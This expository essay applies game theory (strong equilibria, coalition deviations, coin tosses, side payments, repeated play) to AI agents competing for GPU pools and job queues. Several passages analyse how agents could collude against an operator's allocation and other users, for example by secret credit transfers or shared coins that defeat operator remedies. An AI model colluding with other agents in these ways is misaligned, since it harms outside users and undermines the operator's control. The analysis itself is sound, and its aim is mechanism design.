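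If the agents choose in the wrong order, they may not reach a strong equilibrium. In one of Milchtaich's examples, agent 1 likes pool 1 best, while agents 2 and 3 both like pool 2 best. If agent 1 takes pool 1, agent 2 will take pool 2, and agent 3 will then join agent 1 in pool 1. Agent 1 foresees this and takes pool 2. Agent 2 then takes pool 3, and agent 3 takes pool 1. This is not a strong equilibrium, because agents 1 and 3 would both gain by trading places.

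The second of the three conditions fails when congestion spills over from one resource to another. Kawasaki, Konishi and Yukawa (2018), in *Equilibria in Bottleneck Games*, study commuters who choose when to set out on a road that lets through a fixed number of cars in each time slot. Cars that do not get through must queue into the next slot, so an early departure can delay people who leave later. If all the commuters have the same preferences, any Nash equilibrium is strong, but a Nash equilibrium may not exist. If their preferences differ, the only Nash equilibrium may not be strong. In an example with five commuters, three can change their departure times together and all gain. AI agents that choose when to submit jobs are in a similar position if unfinished work carries over to the next hour.

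### Jobs of unequal size

Andelman and colleagues consider jobs that place different loads on a machine. A job's cost is the total load on the machine where it runs. The same job may also place a larger load on one machine than on another. They suggest this is realistic because some jobs depend mainly on the processor and others on memory.

Every game of this kind has a strong equilibrium, but not every Nash equilibrium is strong. Suppose six jobs of sizes 5, 5, 4, 4, 3 and 3 run on three identical machines.

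| Allocation | Machine 1 | Machine 2 | Machine 3 | Stability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 5 + 5 = 10 | 4 + 3 = 7 | 4 + 3 = 7 | Nash, but not strong |
| After the deviation | 3 + 3 = 6 | 4 + 5 = 9 | 4 + 5 = 9 | Nash |
| Balanced | 5 + 3 = 8 | 5 + 3 = 8 | 4 + 4 = 8 | Strong |

At the starting point, no job can gain by moving alone. A job of size 5, for example, would go from a load of 10 to a load of 12. But the two largest jobs can trade places with the two smallest. The large jobs then face a load of 9 instead of 10, and the small jobs a load of 6 instead of 7. Andelman and colleagues note that the new allocation withstands any further deviation, so the starting point is neither strong nor coalition-proof. The two jobs of size 4 are outside the coalition, and they face a load of 9 instead of 7. When jobs differ in size, a coalition that leaves a Nash equilibrium can therefore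 harm outsiders. This requires at least three machines, because with two identical machines every Nash equilibrium is strong, whatever the sizes of the jobs.

To prove that a strong equilibrium always exists, we can list the agents' costs from highest to lowest and compare lists in dictionary order, so that the first position where two lists differ decides which is lower. At the starting point the list is 10, 10, 7, 7, 7, 7. After the deviation it is 9, 9, 9, 9, 6, 6, which is lower because 9 is less than 10. *Strong Nash Equilibria in Games with the Lexicographical Improvement Property* (Harks, Klimm and Möhring, 2009) shows that every profitable deviation by a coalition lowers the list in this way.

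Let $C$ be the highest cost of any coalition member before the deviation. If a machine's load has risen, at least one member must have moved there. The deviation lowered that member's cost, so it is now below $C$. All agents on a machine have the same cost, so any cost that has risen is still below $C$. Agents whose cost was $C$ or more are therefore no worse off, and at least one whose cost was $C$ now has a lower cost. The new list is thus lower than the old one.

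There are only finitely many allocations, so coalitions cannot keep deviating forever, and the allocation where they stop is a strong equilibrium. The allocation with the lowest list is always a strong equilibrium. In the example, this is the balanced allocation, where every job has a cost of 8. Harks and colleagues show that the allocation with the lowest list is also fair in the sense that no agent could do better unless another agent that was already at least as badly off did worse.

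They add that their results carry over to super-strong equilibrium, but this cannot be right. Three equal jobs on two identical machines have costs of 2, 2 and 1. If one of the two jobs sharing a machine moves to the other machine, its own cost stays at 2 and the cost of the job it leaves falls to 1. The list of costs is still 2, 2, 1, so the argument breaks down. Andelman and colleagues use this game to show that a super-strong equilibrium may not exist.

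### Resources that improve with use

Some resources become cheaper as more agents use them. Suppose agents rent a server together and split a fixed fee. Rozenfeld and Tennenholtz prove that if each agent picks one resource and more users never make a resource worse, a strong equilibrium exists and a simple greedy method finds it:

1. For each resource, work out the payoff it would give if every unassigned agent that is allowed to use it did so.
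2. Assign all those agents to the resource with the highest payoff.
3. Repeat with the remaining agents until each one has a resource.

Agents assigned in the first round get the highest payoff possible in the game, so none of them would join a deviation. With those agents fixed, the agents assigned in the second round get the highest payoff still available, and the same reasoning applies to every later round.

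A Nash equilibrium may be much worse than the outcome of the greedy method. In Rozenfeld and Tennenholtz's example, two agents can each use a facility that costs 2 or one that costs 1, and they split the cost if they choose the same one. If both use the expensive facility, each pays 1. An agent that switched alone would also pay 1, so this is a Nash equilibrium. If both switched, each would pay 0.5. The greedy method sends both to the cheap facility.

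This existence result does not extend to agents with different preferences. Milchtaich gives a game with three agents and three resources in which every agent benefits when others choose the same resource, but there is no pure-strategy Nash equilibrium.

The result also fails if some resources improve with use while others get worse. Holzman and Monderer (2014), in *Strong equilibrium in network congestion games*, describe two drivers who choose between two roads. Road A costs a driver 0 alone and 2 if both use it, while road B costs 3 alone and 1 if both use it. Each driver does better on A whatever the other does, so both take A, at a cost of 2 each. If both switched to B, the cost would be only 1 each. This is a Prisoner's Dilemma, so the game has no strong equilibrium even though each driver makes a single choice.

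Adaptive infrastructure can produce resources of this mixed kind. In *Equilibria in Routing Games With Connected Autonomous Vehicles May Not Be Strong*, Psarou, Descormier and Kucharski (2025) simulated 15 vehicles choosing between two routes, with traffic lights that adjusted to the traffic. Ten were self-driving and could coordinate. When all 15 took the first route, none could arrive sooner by switching alone. But three of the self-driving cars could all arrive sooner by switching together, delaying other road users and giving a fourth a reason to follow.

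The three cars gained by moving together to a route that had been empty. The first step of Holzman and Law-Yone's proof rules this out when extra traffic never makes a route faster. Computing services may create similar opportunities. If a cloud provider starts extra machines only when demand for a pool passes a threshold, a group of agents might gain by pushing demand past the threshold together when none could do so alone.

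### Bundles of resources

Rosenthal's theorem guarantees a Nash equilibrium even when each agent uses several resources at once, but a strong equilibrium may not exist. Suppose agent 1 uses pool x, agent 2 uses pool y, and each may also use the other's pool. A pool is worth 5 to an agent that has it alone and 2 to each of two agents that share it, so an agent still never benefits from another agent joining its pool.

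If both agents keep to their own pools, each gets 5. If agent 1 takes both pools while agent 2 keeps to y, agent 1 gets 5 from x and 2 from y, a total of 7, while agent 2 gets only 2. If both agents take both pools, each gets 2 from each pool, a total of 4.

| Payoffs to agents 1 and 2 | Agent 2 uses only y | Agent 2 uses both pools |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 uses only x | 5, 5 | 2, 7 |
| Agent 1 uses both pools | 7, 2 | 4, 4 |

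Taking the second pool adds 2 to an agent's payoff whatever the other does, so the only Nash equilibrium is for both to take everything. Both would be better off if they held back together. This is another Prisoner's Dilemma, so taking everything is coalition-proof but there is no strong equilibrium.

The proof for single choices fails here because it relies on a fixed total load. When the two agents agree to hold back, each pool's load falls from two to one and no other load rises. This cannot happen when every agent always uses exactly one resource.

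The values also matter, because the dilemma arises when two users together get less out of a pool than one would alone. If a pool were worth 3 to a sole user instead of 5, holding back would give each agent 3 while taking everything would still give each 4, and taking everything would be a strong equilibrium.

Holzman and Law-Yone found the general pattern behind such failures and named it a bad configuration. It consists of two resources, x and y, and three available actions: one that uses x without y, one that uses y without x, and one that uses both. The two-pool example contains all three. If crowding never helps and the available actions contain no bad configuration, a strong equilibrium exists whatever the costs. If they do contain one, a strong equilibrium exists for some costs but not for others.

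### Trees and networks

Actions without a bad configuration always fit into a tree. Each point of the tree below the root stands for a different resource, and an action consists of all the resources on a path from the root down to a permitted stopping point. For example, an agent that chooses a data centre and then one of the GPU pools inside it uses both the data centre's network link and the pool. No agent can use a pool without the link of the data centre that houses it, so there is no bad configuration.

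Now suppose that each agent chooses one of several storage services and one of several GPU pools, in any combination. One action uses the first storage service with the second pool, another uses the second storage service with the first pool, and a third uses the first of each. The first storage service and the first pool then form a bad configuration, even though no agent takes more than it needs. Giving agents two independent choices is therefore enough to lose the guarantee of a strong equilibrium.

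When all agents have the same options and those options form a tree, equilibria are easy to find. *Greediness and Equilibrium in Congestion Games* (2011) shows that the Nash equilibria are then exactly the outcomes that agents reach by joining one at a time and choosing the best option at that point. It also cites a theorem by Dimitris Fotakis that if agents start from any outcome and switch in turn to their best available options, they reach a Nash equilibrium in at most as many steps as there are agents.

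Holzman and Monderer restate the condition for networks, where each agent picks a route and its cost is the sum of the costs of the links on that route. They build networks from single links by placing two networks side by side between the same endpoints or by joining two networks end to end. A network is extension-parallel if every end-to-end join adds only a single link. If a link's cost never falls as more agents use it, extension-parallel networks are exactly the ones that guarantee a strong equilibrium, and every Nash equilibrium on them is strong. This is true even if agents start and finish at different points.

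The guarantee covers more networks if costs never rise with use. A series-parallel network allows any two parts to be joined end to end, whereas a multiextension-parallel network allows this only if at least one part is a set of parallel links between two points.

| Where agents start and finish | Networks that guarantee a strong equilibrium if costs never fall with use | Networks that guarantee one if costs never rise with use |
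|---|---|---|
| Same start, same finish | Extension-parallel | All |
| Same start, any finish | Extension-parallel | Series-parallel |
| Any start, any finish | Extension-parallel | Multiextension-parallel |

Rozenfeld and Tennenholtz had reached an apparently opposite conclusion. They found that games where agents help each other by sharing resources are less stable, and that a strong equilibrium is guaranteed essentially only when each agent chooses a single resource. The results differ because Rozenfeld and Tennenholtz allow any agent to be barred from any action, while Holzman and Monderer let each agent take any route between its own endpoints.

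One of Rozenfeld and Tennenholtz's constructions shows why such restrictions matter. It has two agents, who use too little, unlike those in the two-pool example, who use too much. Resources x and y each cost 3 to a sole user and 1 to each of two users. Agent 1 must use x and may add y, while agent 2 must use y and may add x. Each agent's total cost is 3 if neither adds a resource and 2 if both do. But adding a resource raises an agent's own cost by 1 and benefits only the other agent, so neither will do it alone.

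### When the slowest resource decides

In all these examples, an agent adds up the costs or benefits of its resources. Harks and colleagues study agents whose cost is that of the worst resource they use. Communication networks often work like this, because a connection is only as fast as its most congested link.

A strong equilibrium then exists for every set of bundles, including those with bad configurations. The dictionary argument for unequal jobs carries over almost unchanged. If a resource's cost has risen, a member of the coalition must have started using it, and that member's total cost is at least the resource's cost. Since the member gained, the resource's cost must still be below the highest cost any member had before. The result holds even if costs depend on which agents share a resource, as long as an extra user never lowers them. However, a Nash equilibrium may not be strong,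 so an operator still has to consider coalitions when choosing among equilibria.

### Which AI jobs are single choices

An agent makes a single choice when it sends a prompt to one of several copies of a model, or a job to one of several queues. Prompts and jobs vary in length, so the results for unequal jobs usually apply. In that case a strong equilibrium exists, but an allocation that looks stable may not be one.

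A job that needs GPUs, memory and bandwidth can still involve a single choice if the three come as a package. Suppose each server has its own GPUs, memory and network link, and a job uses all three on the same server. The packages do not overlap, so each server can be treated as one resource whose cost is the sum of its parts' costs. Rozenfeld and Tennenholtz use the same technique in their proofs.

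Large training runs are less likely to fit this description. A run spread over many machines may use GPUs from one pool, data from shared storage and bandwidth on a network that carries other jobs' traffic. If its agent can choose these separately, there will usually be bad configurations, and the outcome depends on how the delays combine. Delays add up if the run has to load its data, then compute, then send its results. If it does all three at once, its pace depends mainly on the slowest, and the result of Harks and colleagues applies. Real training runs probably fall in between, because they overlap only some of these stages.

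The hardest case is an agent that can decide how much of each resource to take. The agents that made large memory reservations in Huang and colleagues' shared-cluster experiment had this freedom, and they used it much as both agents in the two-pool example do when they take the second pool. Limiting what each agent may take can restore stability. If each agent in the two-pool example could use only one pool, both would get 5, and Holzman and Law-Yone's theorem would apply again.

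## Shared randomness, side payments and repeated play

The guarantee for single choices covers coalitions whose members don't randomize, don't pay one another and play only once. Such a coalition often fails because some members would lose from a joint move and refuse to take part. Agents that can toss a coin, pay one another or take turns can share the benefit so that every member gains, and a resource selection game may then have no strong equilibrium. Many AI agents could do all of these things. Only some of the resulting deals need enforcement to last.

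### Tossing a coin

Rozenfeld and Tennenholtz give an example with two agents and two resources. Resource 1 has a cost of 2 for an agent using it alone and 4 for each agent if both use it. For resource 2, these costs are 5 and 10. Resource 1 has the lower cost for each agent whatever the other does, so both choose it and each has a cost of 4. This is a strong equilibrium if the agents don't randomize, because an agent that moved to resource 2 would have a cost of at least 5.

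Suppose instead that they toss a coin and the loser moves. The winner pays 2 and the loser pays 5, so before the toss each expects to pay

$$\tfrac12 \cdot 2 + \tfrac12 \cdot 5 = 3.5.$$

This is a correlated deviation, in which a coalition picks its actions with a shared random draw. A joint policy is a correlated strong equilibrium if no coalition has such a deviation that lowers every member's expected cost. This game has no correlated strong equilibrium. If a joint policy sometimes assigns an agent to resource 2, that agent would do better by always picking resource 1. The only other joint policy always assigns both agents to resource 1, and the coin toss gives both a lower expected cost.

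The earlier proof showed that whenever a coalition leaves a Nash equilibrium, at least one member fails to gain. That is still true after each toss, but which member it is depends on the toss, so before the toss both can expect to gain.

Rozenfeld and Tennenholtz state a general result but omit the proof. If crowding never helps, and there are at least two agents and two available actions, then for some costs and permitted actions the game has no correlated strong equilibrium. When agents don't randomize, an operator could guarantee a strong equilibrium by offering only bundles of resources that fit into a tree, but no such restriction guarantees a correlated strong equilibrium unless it leaves the agents with no choice.

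Many games still have a correlated strong equilibrium. If resource 1 cost 3 instead of 4 when shared, both agents would stay there, because the coin toss would raise their expected cost from 3 to 3.5. A coin toss is most tempting when one more user makes a resource much slower, as happened with the shared GPU server described earlier when it was near its limit.

In the two-agent example, the coin toss lowers the total cost from 8 to 7 and harms nobody else, so an operator might welcome it. But a coin toss can also hurt outsiders. In the earlier example of three GPU pools, six agents settled with three in pool A, two in B and one in C. The two agents in B wait 6 hours each. If they toss a coin and the loser moves to C, the winner waits 3 hours and the loser 8, so each has an expected wait of 5.5 hours. The agent already in C now waits 8 hours instead of 4, and the total waiting time rises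 from 34 hours to 37. The original allocation is a strong equilibrium, but two agents can still gain on average by using a coin toss to deviate from it. The operator cannot prevent this by drawing lots for the places every morning, because the two agents that draw pool B can still toss their own coin.

Agents can gain a little without a shared coin. In the two-agent example, if each agent independently moves to resource 2 with probability $p$, its expected cost is $4 - p + 7p^2$, which is lowest at $p = 1/14$, where it is about 3.96. Independent randomisation lowers each agent's expected cost by only about 0.04, compared with 0.5 for the shared coin, because both agents sometimes move at once.

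### Whether the loser moves

After the toss, the loser can lower its cost from 5 to 4 by staying on resource 1, so the deal is not self-enforcing and a coalition-proof equilibrium need not withstand it. Staying on resource 1 meets the condition of Moreno and Wooders given earlier, because it is the only outcome left once inferior actions are deleted, so it is coalition-proof even against coin tosses.

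The deal between the two agents in pool B has the same weakness. As long as the other four agents stay where they are, B is the best pool for each of the two, whatever the other does. The loser of the toss would wait 8 hours in C but only 6 if it broke its promise and stayed in B. Either deal therefore poses little risk to an operator if the agents play once and cannot commit. The operator loses that protection if the agents can read each other's code, sign an enforceable contract or hand their choices to a common scheduler that carries out the result of the toss.

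When each agent picks one resource and crowding helps, as when agents split the fixed fee for a server, a coalition can't gain by tossing coins to deviate from a strong equilibrium. Rozenfeld and Tennenholtz prove that every strong equilibrium in these games is also a correlated strong equilibrium. Suppose a coalition could gain by tossing a coin. At least one result must put the member that was best off before the deviation on a resource where it earns more. All members on that resource earn the same, and none earned more than this member before, so they all gain. They could have chosen that resource together without a coin, and would have earned at least as much if the other members had stayed put. The starting point was therefore not a strong equilibrium.

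### Where agents get a coin

Two agents can use almost any number they both see as a coin flip, including a shared random seed, a job number or the last digit of a timestamp. Agents that can exchange messages can also generate a coin flip themselves. Each sends a random 0 or 1 at the same moment, and one agent moves if the digits match, the other if they differ. Neither can bias the result alone. To rule out shared randomness, an operator would therefore have to block communication as well as hide the seeds and clocks, which seems hard on a shared cluster.

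Ordinary conversation may be enough for players to coordinate their actions. Moreno and Wooders (1998), in *An Experimental Study of Communication and Coordination in Noncooperative Games*, let human subjects talk freely before they played a simple game. The subjects did coordinate, and statistical tests rejected the hypothesis that they were playing a Nash equilibrium, in which players act independently.

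An operator that uses a random draw must also consider whether agents can talk before or after the draw. In the game of Chicken described earlier, the players wanted to change the mediator's lottery before it gave them instructions but not afterwards. Bloch and Dutta (2008), in *Correlated Equilibria, Incomplete Information and Coalitional Deviations*, show that the reverse can also happen. In their example, a lottery gives two players 4 each half the time and 1 each otherwise, an average of 2.5. The players could instead move together to a Nash equilibrium that gives them 2 each. They have no reason to do so before the draw, but if they can talk afterwards, they will switch whenever the draw gives them 1. A player with a good draw has no reason to fake a bad one, since it would give up 4 to get 2.

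The safe equilibrium is not stable either, because both players would prefer to go back to the lottery. Bloch and Dutta show that no joint policy in this game is coalition-proof if players can plan deviations after they receive their instructions.

### Paying one another

In the earlier game with three agents and two identical queues, each user's cost is 1, 2 or 3 at loads of one, two and three. When two agents share a queue, either can move to the other queue and cut its partner's cost from 2 to 1, but its own cost stays at 2, so it gains nothing unless its partner pays it to move.

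If the partner pays the mover 0.5, both end up with a net cost of 1.5 instead of 2. The mover now shares a queue with the third agent, and those two can make the same deal. Every two-and-one split contains such a pair. If all three agents share a queue, any of them can leave alone and cut its cost from 3 to 1. So no allocation is stable with side payments. The total cost of a two-and-one split is always 5, so the third agent loses whatever the pair gains.

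If a coalition can make side payments, it profits from any deviation that lowers its members' total cost. Liu and colleagues therefore measure a coalition's incentive to deviate by its average gain per member. They call the largest such gain the coalition exploitability of a joint policy. Coalition exploitability is 0.5 in both the two-agent coin toss and this example.

The deals differ in how long they last. In the coin-toss example, the loser wants to go back on its promise. In the queues, the mover's cost is 2 whichever queue it joins, so it has no reason to return. Even if its partner refuses to make the side payment, the mover is no worse off than before. If deviations count when one member gains and none loses, no allocation in this game is even coalition-proof.

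Instead of making payments, the pair can toss a coin to decide who moves, which gives each an expected cost of 1.5. The operator can counter coin tosses, though not payments, by privately tossing a coin to send agents 1 and 2 to different queues and sending agent 3 to a queue at random. Agents 1 and 2 then each have an expected cost of 1.5, and agent 3's cost is always 2. Agent 3 would like to team up with agent 1, but agent 2 is equally likely to be in either queue, so nothing the pair does can bring agent 1's expected cost below 1.5.

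This remedy depends on secrecy. If agent 1 shows agent 3 its instruction, both know that agent 2 is in the other queue. They can then both gain by using a weighted coin to decide which of them joins agent 2. If agents can pay each other, the remedy fails even when the instructions stay secret. Agents 1 and 3 can lower their expected total cost from 3.5 to 3 by always choosing different queues, and agent 3 can compensate agent 1.

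Payments can cause instability even if only one fixed team can make them. *Equilibrium and Potential in Coalitional Congestion Games* (Kuniavsky and Smorodinsky, 2011) describes a team of three that tries to leave one member alone on a resource, while a fourth agent keeps moving to join that member.

AI agents can make side payments to one another if their platform lets them transfer computing credits, budgets or places in a queue. An operator can block these transfers by tying each allowance to one agent, but an agent might still compensate a partner by doing some of its work or by giving up a good place later.

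### Taking turns

Agents that meet repeatedly can share a benefit without shared randomness or side payments. Consider four agents and two identical resources, where each agent's cost is 1, 4, 5 or 6 when one, two, three or four agents use the same resource. These costs satisfy a condition that Feldman and Tennenholtz use in a proof about repeated games. If the agents play once, two agents on each resource is a strong equilibrium, and each agent's cost is 4. Over three rounds, each agent's total cost is 12.

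Now suppose agents 1, 2 and 3 form a coalition. In every round, two of them share a resource with agent 4 and the third has the other resource to itself. The three members take turns having a resource to themselves.

| | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agent 3 | Agent 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round 1 | 1 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Round 2 | 5 | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| Round 3 | 5 | 5 | 1 | 5 |
| Total | 11 | 11 | 11 | 15 |
| Total with an even split | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 |

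Each member saves 1, and the outsider pays 3 more. The members gain because they would rather have one very good round and two slightly bad ones than three average ones. If $b(k)$ is the cost at load $k$, the condition is

$$b(1) + 2\,b(3) < 3\,b(2).$$

Feldman and Tennenholtz show that a joint policy for a repeated game cannot deter the coalition, even if it makes later actions depend on earlier ones. They work backwards from the last round, where no agent has to fear retaliation because no round follows. Agent 4 will not share a resource with two or more others, because its cost would be at least 5 and moving would reduce it to at most 4. The other three will not all use one resource while agent 4 has the other, because if one of them moved, the cost to each of the three would fall from 5 to 4. The last round must therefore end with two agents on each resource, whatever happened earlier.

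Each agent's cost in the last round is 4 regardless of earlier play, so the policy cannot use that round to reward or punish what agents did in the second round. The same reasoning then applies to the second round, and after that to the first. A stable policy would therefore have to split the agents evenly in every round, but the coalition can do better than that by taking turns, so no strong equilibrium exists.

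The coalition has to predict which resource agent 4 will choose. If agent 4 picks at random each round, it joins the two members half the time and the lone member half the time. If the members take turns, each has an expected cost of 11.5 over three rounds, and agent 4 has an expected cost of 13.5. Choosing at random halves agent 4's loss, but the coalition still gains.

The turn-taking deal unravels backward from the last round if its members cannot commit. In that round, either member sharing with agent 4 could cut its cost from 5 to 4 by joining the lone member. Agent 3, whose turn alone comes last, would then have costs of 5, 5 and 4, a total of 14. If it foresees this, it will not take part. The argument is different when a member can take a bad turn without raising its own cost. In the game with three agents and two queues, two agents that share a queue can take turns moving out of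 it, and the mover's cost is 2 whichever queue it chooses.

### When the game has no known end

The backward argument works only if agents know which round is the last. If they do not, they can always punish or reward one another later. This can restore stability, but the stable outcome may be the one a coalition wanted.

Aumann (1961), in *The Core of a Cooperative Game Without Side Payments*, considers games that repeat forever and whose players care about their long-run average payoff. A coalition may hesitate to take a temporary advantage for fear of retaliation. An outcome is therefore stable unless some coalition can answer every strategy the outsiders might adopt, including random ones, with a reply that makes all its members better off. Aumann shows that these stable outcomes, called the β-core, are exactly the payoffs of strong equilibria in the repeated game. Neyman, in *Aumann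 Awarded Nobel Prize*, explains that if only single players can deviate, the same method leads to the folk theorem, under which any feasible outcome can be an equilibrium if each player gets at least what it could secure alone.

In the two-agent example, both agents could stay on resource 1 forever, each with a cost of 4 per round. This is not a strong equilibrium of the repeated game, because they could alternate between the resources and lower their average cost to 3.5 each. Alternating is a strong equilibrium because an agent acting alone cannot guarantee itself a cost below 4, and the pair cannot bring its total cost below 7. Repetition thus gives this game a strong equilibrium, in which each agent's average cost over time equals its expected cost with the coin.

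With four agents, the threat of retaliation by one does not deter the other three from abandoning the even split. Even if agent 4 responds by choosing at random, the other three can each have an average cost of about 3.83 per round, which is less than 4. This assumes that the three can commit to taking turns forever.

*Coalitions in Repeated Games* drops that assumption. In its model, a coalition can agree on what its members do in the current round but cannot bind them later. The members expect everyone to follow the joint policy from the next round on, including any punishment it prescribes. A policy is a perfect coalitional equilibrium if no coalition can ever gain from such a one-round deviation, even during a punishment.

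Under this definition, repeating a strong equilibrium of the one-shot game is always stable. The result applies directly to resource selection games in which coalitions choose definite actions without payments. In the four-agent example, the two members who would be worse off in the first round refuse to join, since nobody can promise them a better turn later. Turn-taking can therefore break the even split only if the agents can commit to future turns or change what everyone expects next.

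### Punishing one member

Punishments can also stabilise games that have no stable outcome when played once. *Coalitions in Repeated Games* describes three people who decide each month which two of them will share a room. Their preferences match those in the partner game described earlier, which has no coalition-proof equilibrium. Ann likes Bella best, Bella likes Carol best and Carol likes Ann best. Each values living with her favourite at 3, living with the other at 2 and living alone at 1.

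Suppose Ann and Bella share. Bella and Carol would both gain this month by moving in together. But the policy says that if they do, Ann and Carol will share from next month and Bella will live alone. Let $\delta$, a number between 0 and 1, be the weight that each person gives to next month relative to this one. Bella refuses Carol's offer if

$$(1 - \delta)\cdot 3 + \delta \cdot 1 \le 2,$$

which is true when $\delta$ is at least 1/2. Carol would lose nothing from the punishment, but she cannot deviate without Bella.

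The general method is to choose one member of each possible coalition as a scapegoat and punish only that member if the coalition deviates. A coalition needs every member's consent, so it is enough to make one refuse. If players are patient enough and no two have perfectly aligned interests, deterring coalitions this way is no harder than deterring individuals, and the method can sustain any feasible outcome in which each player gets strictly more than the payoff the others could hold it to.

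Punishing everyone equally does not work, because the whole group would rather skip the punishment. In the two-agent example, a policy might tell the agents to alternate, and to stay on resource 1 forever if either breaks the pattern. Once the punishment starts, both would agree to resume alternating. A better rule requires an agent that skips its turn on resource 2 to take that turn in the next round. The total cost is then 7 in every round, even during the punishment, so the agents never have a joint reason to deviate. An agent will take its turn if $\delta$ is at least 1/2.

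The scapegoat method fails when all members of a coalition have the same interests, because a policy cannot hurt one without hurting the rest. AI agents scored only on their team's result have the same interests, but agents that each care about their own job's waiting time do not, even if they are copies of the same model.

### Secret payments

*Coalitions in Repeated Games* finds that whether payments help a coalition resist punishment depends on whether outsiders can see them. Members could use payments to compensate the scapegoat, but if outsiders can see the payments, the policy can choose its scapegoat according to who paid whom.

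In one example, a firm can buy up to ten units of a good each period, each worth $1 to it, from two suppliers that have no costs. In a single period, the firm can play the suppliers against each other and keep the whole $10. With repetition and $\delta = 2/3$, a policy can give the firm $4 and each supplier $3. Suppose the firm and one supplier cut out the other. If the firm keeps at least $4 in that period, everyone reverts permanently to the firm keeping the whole $10. The supplier then gets at most $6 once and nothing afterwards, which is worth $2 per period on average instead of $3. If the firm keeps less than $4, the deal has already made it worse off, so no punishment is necessary.

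If payments are secret, the others can see that the firm and the supplier have made a deal, but not how they divided the money. Suppose any such deal now triggers the permanent punishment. The firm can give the supplier the entire $10 in the first period, which is worth about $3.33 per period to the supplier, more than $3. The firm gets nothing at first but $10 in every later period, worth about $6.67 per period, so it gains too. In general, if a coalition can pay its members secretly, no punishment can hold its total payoff below what a single player controlling all of them could secure.

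A public record of credit transfers on an AI platform would therefore make it easier to deter coalitions. Secret favours between agents would weaken that deterrent, even if everyone could see which agents were cooperating. The record would help whoever sets the punishments, so colluding agents could also use it to deter their own members from defecting.

Agents need memory, or access to records, to punish one another. An agent that starts afresh with each job and cares only about that job is effectively playing the game only once. It could still follow a rota based on the clock and a list of names, but it would have no reason to accept a bad turn for the sake of a later agent. If agents keep their identities and care about their results over many jobs, turn-taking and punishment become possible.

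## Limits on coalition size and on who can collude

An operator who cannot find an outcome that withstands every coalition may be able to rule some coalitions out, by knowing either that colluding groups will be small or which agents can work together. A limit on size often doesn't help, because a pair can be enough to break a joint policy. It is much more useful to know which agents can work together, since the operator can place them where they have little to gain by colluding. Both assumptions are less reliable for AI agents, because their ties overlap and their owners can start more copies of them.

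### Small groups and known groups

A k-strong equilibrium has to withstand joint deviations by every group of up to $k$ agents. A partition equilibrium, which Feldman and Tennenholtz introduced, only has to withstand joint deviations by the groups in one fixed division of the agents, such as the agents that each company runs. With ten agents, 45 different pairs could collude under a size limit of two, but only five could if the agents are divided into fixed pairs.

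In the earlier game, three agents choose between two identical queues, and each agent's cost equals its queue's load. If any pair may form and agents can pay one another, the two agents that share a queue will always deviate, with one paying the other to switch queues. A size limit of two doesn't prevent this, because the deviating group is a pair.

Now suppose agents 1 and 2 can make deals with each other, but agent 3 can't make any. The operator puts agents 1 and 3 in the first queue and agent 2 in the second. Agents 1 and 2 then have a total wait of 3. Their total would be 4 if both used the second queue and 6 if both used the first, so they have nothing to gain, with or without payments between them. Agent 3's wait is 2 and would stay the same if it moved.

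Limiting coalition size can also fail to guarantee a stable outcome when coalitions can randomise. Andelman and colleagues prove that with at least five identical machines and more than three times as many equal jobs, no outcome is stable against groups of up to four that can randomise, even if each member does so independently.

### Spreading groups out

If a deviation counts only when every member strictly gains, a known division adds nothing to the basic existence result for a single round, because a strong equilibrium withstands all groups anyway. The division becomes useful when groups also deviate in cases where one member gains and none loses. The three-agent game has no outcome that withstands every group of this kind. Feldman and Tennenholtz prove that some outcome withstands all the groups in a known division in each of these cases:

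- All resources are identical, and cost strictly rises with load.
- There are two resources, which may differ, and cost strictly rises with load.
- No group has more than two members, and cost never falls as load rises.

Their method starts from a Nash equilibrium, keeps the load on each resource the same, and spreads each group's members across the resources as evenly as possible. They call the result a spread-out assignment.

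Suppose five agents use two identical pools, agents 1, 2 and 3 form a group, and agents 4 and 5 act alone. If the whole group uses one pool, one member can move to the other without losing anything, and the other two members gain. Suppose the operator instead puts agents 1, 3 and 5 in pool A and agents 2 and 4 in pool B. If agent 1 then moves to B, agent 3 gains but agent 2 loses, so agent 2 will refuse.

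Caskurlu, Ekici and Kizilkaya (2019) give a simple counting proof for identical resources in *On Existence of Equilibrium Under Social Coalition Structures*. In a Nash equilibrium the loads differ by at most one, so we call the fuller pools busy and the others quiet. Let $s$ be the smallest number of group members in any quiet pool, and suppose the operator has spread the group so that no busy pool holds more than $s + 1$ members.

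If the group deviates without hurting any member, no busy pool can gain a user, and a quiet pool can gain only one. A quiet pool that gains a user becomes busy and holds at least $s + 1$ members. A busy pool that loses users relieves at most $s + 1$ members. Because the total load is fixed, the number of quiet pools that become busy is at least the number of busy pools that lose users. The number of members in busy pools therefore cannot fall, and if one member gains, another must lose.

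*Partition equilibrium always exists in resource selection games* (Anshelevich, Caskurlu and Hate, 2013) proved the general theorem. It covers any number of different resources and any division of the agents into groups, provided that cost strictly rises with load. The equilibrium it guarantees is also a Nash equilibrium. A partition equilibrium need not be one, because the definition covers only moves by whole groups, and an agent might still gain by moving alone at its partners' expense.

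A stable outcome is harder to guarantee when group members can pay each other. Kuniavsky and Smorodinsky treat each group as one player that wants to lower its members' total cost. If each agent picks one resource and no group has more than two members, a stable outcome always exists. With a group of three, one may not exist, as in the earlier example of a team of three and a lone fourth agent. Each of the two identical resources has a cost per user of 0, 12, 16 or 18 at loads of one to four. The team's total cost is 36 in an even split, but only 32 if two members share a resource with the fourth agent and the third member has the other to itself. The fourth agent then switches resources to lower its cost from 16 to 12, which restores the even split, and the team rearranges again.

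In that example, the second user adds 12 to the cost and the third adds only 4. Kuniavsky and Smorodinsky cite an earlier result that a stable outcome exists for groups of any size if each extra user adds at least as much to the cost as the previous one. The shared GPU server described at the start, which slowed mildly at first and then severely, seems to fit this condition. The result also requires each agent to use only one resource. In another of their examples, three agents each use two of three resources, and no stable outcome exists if even one pair pools its costs.

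### Known groups that meet repeatedly

When agents play a known number of rounds, members of a group can take turns benefiting from deviations so that each gains overall. Feldman and Tennenholtz prevent this by giving one member of each group a place that the group cannot improve in any round. That member never gains from a deviation, so the group never has everyone's consent to deviate.

This always works if no group has more than two members, because the operator can put partners on different resources. It also always works if every group has at least two members, but then some agents may be able to gain by moving alone. Suppose two groups of three use two identical pools, and each agent wants its pool's load to be as low as possible. The operator puts one member of each group in pool A and the other four agents in pool B. No move by either group can give its member in A a load below 2,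 so that member blocks the move. But any agent in B could cut its load from 4 to 3 by moving alone. The outcome is stable only if agents never act without their group, which is plausible when one program controls the whole group but doubtful otherwise.

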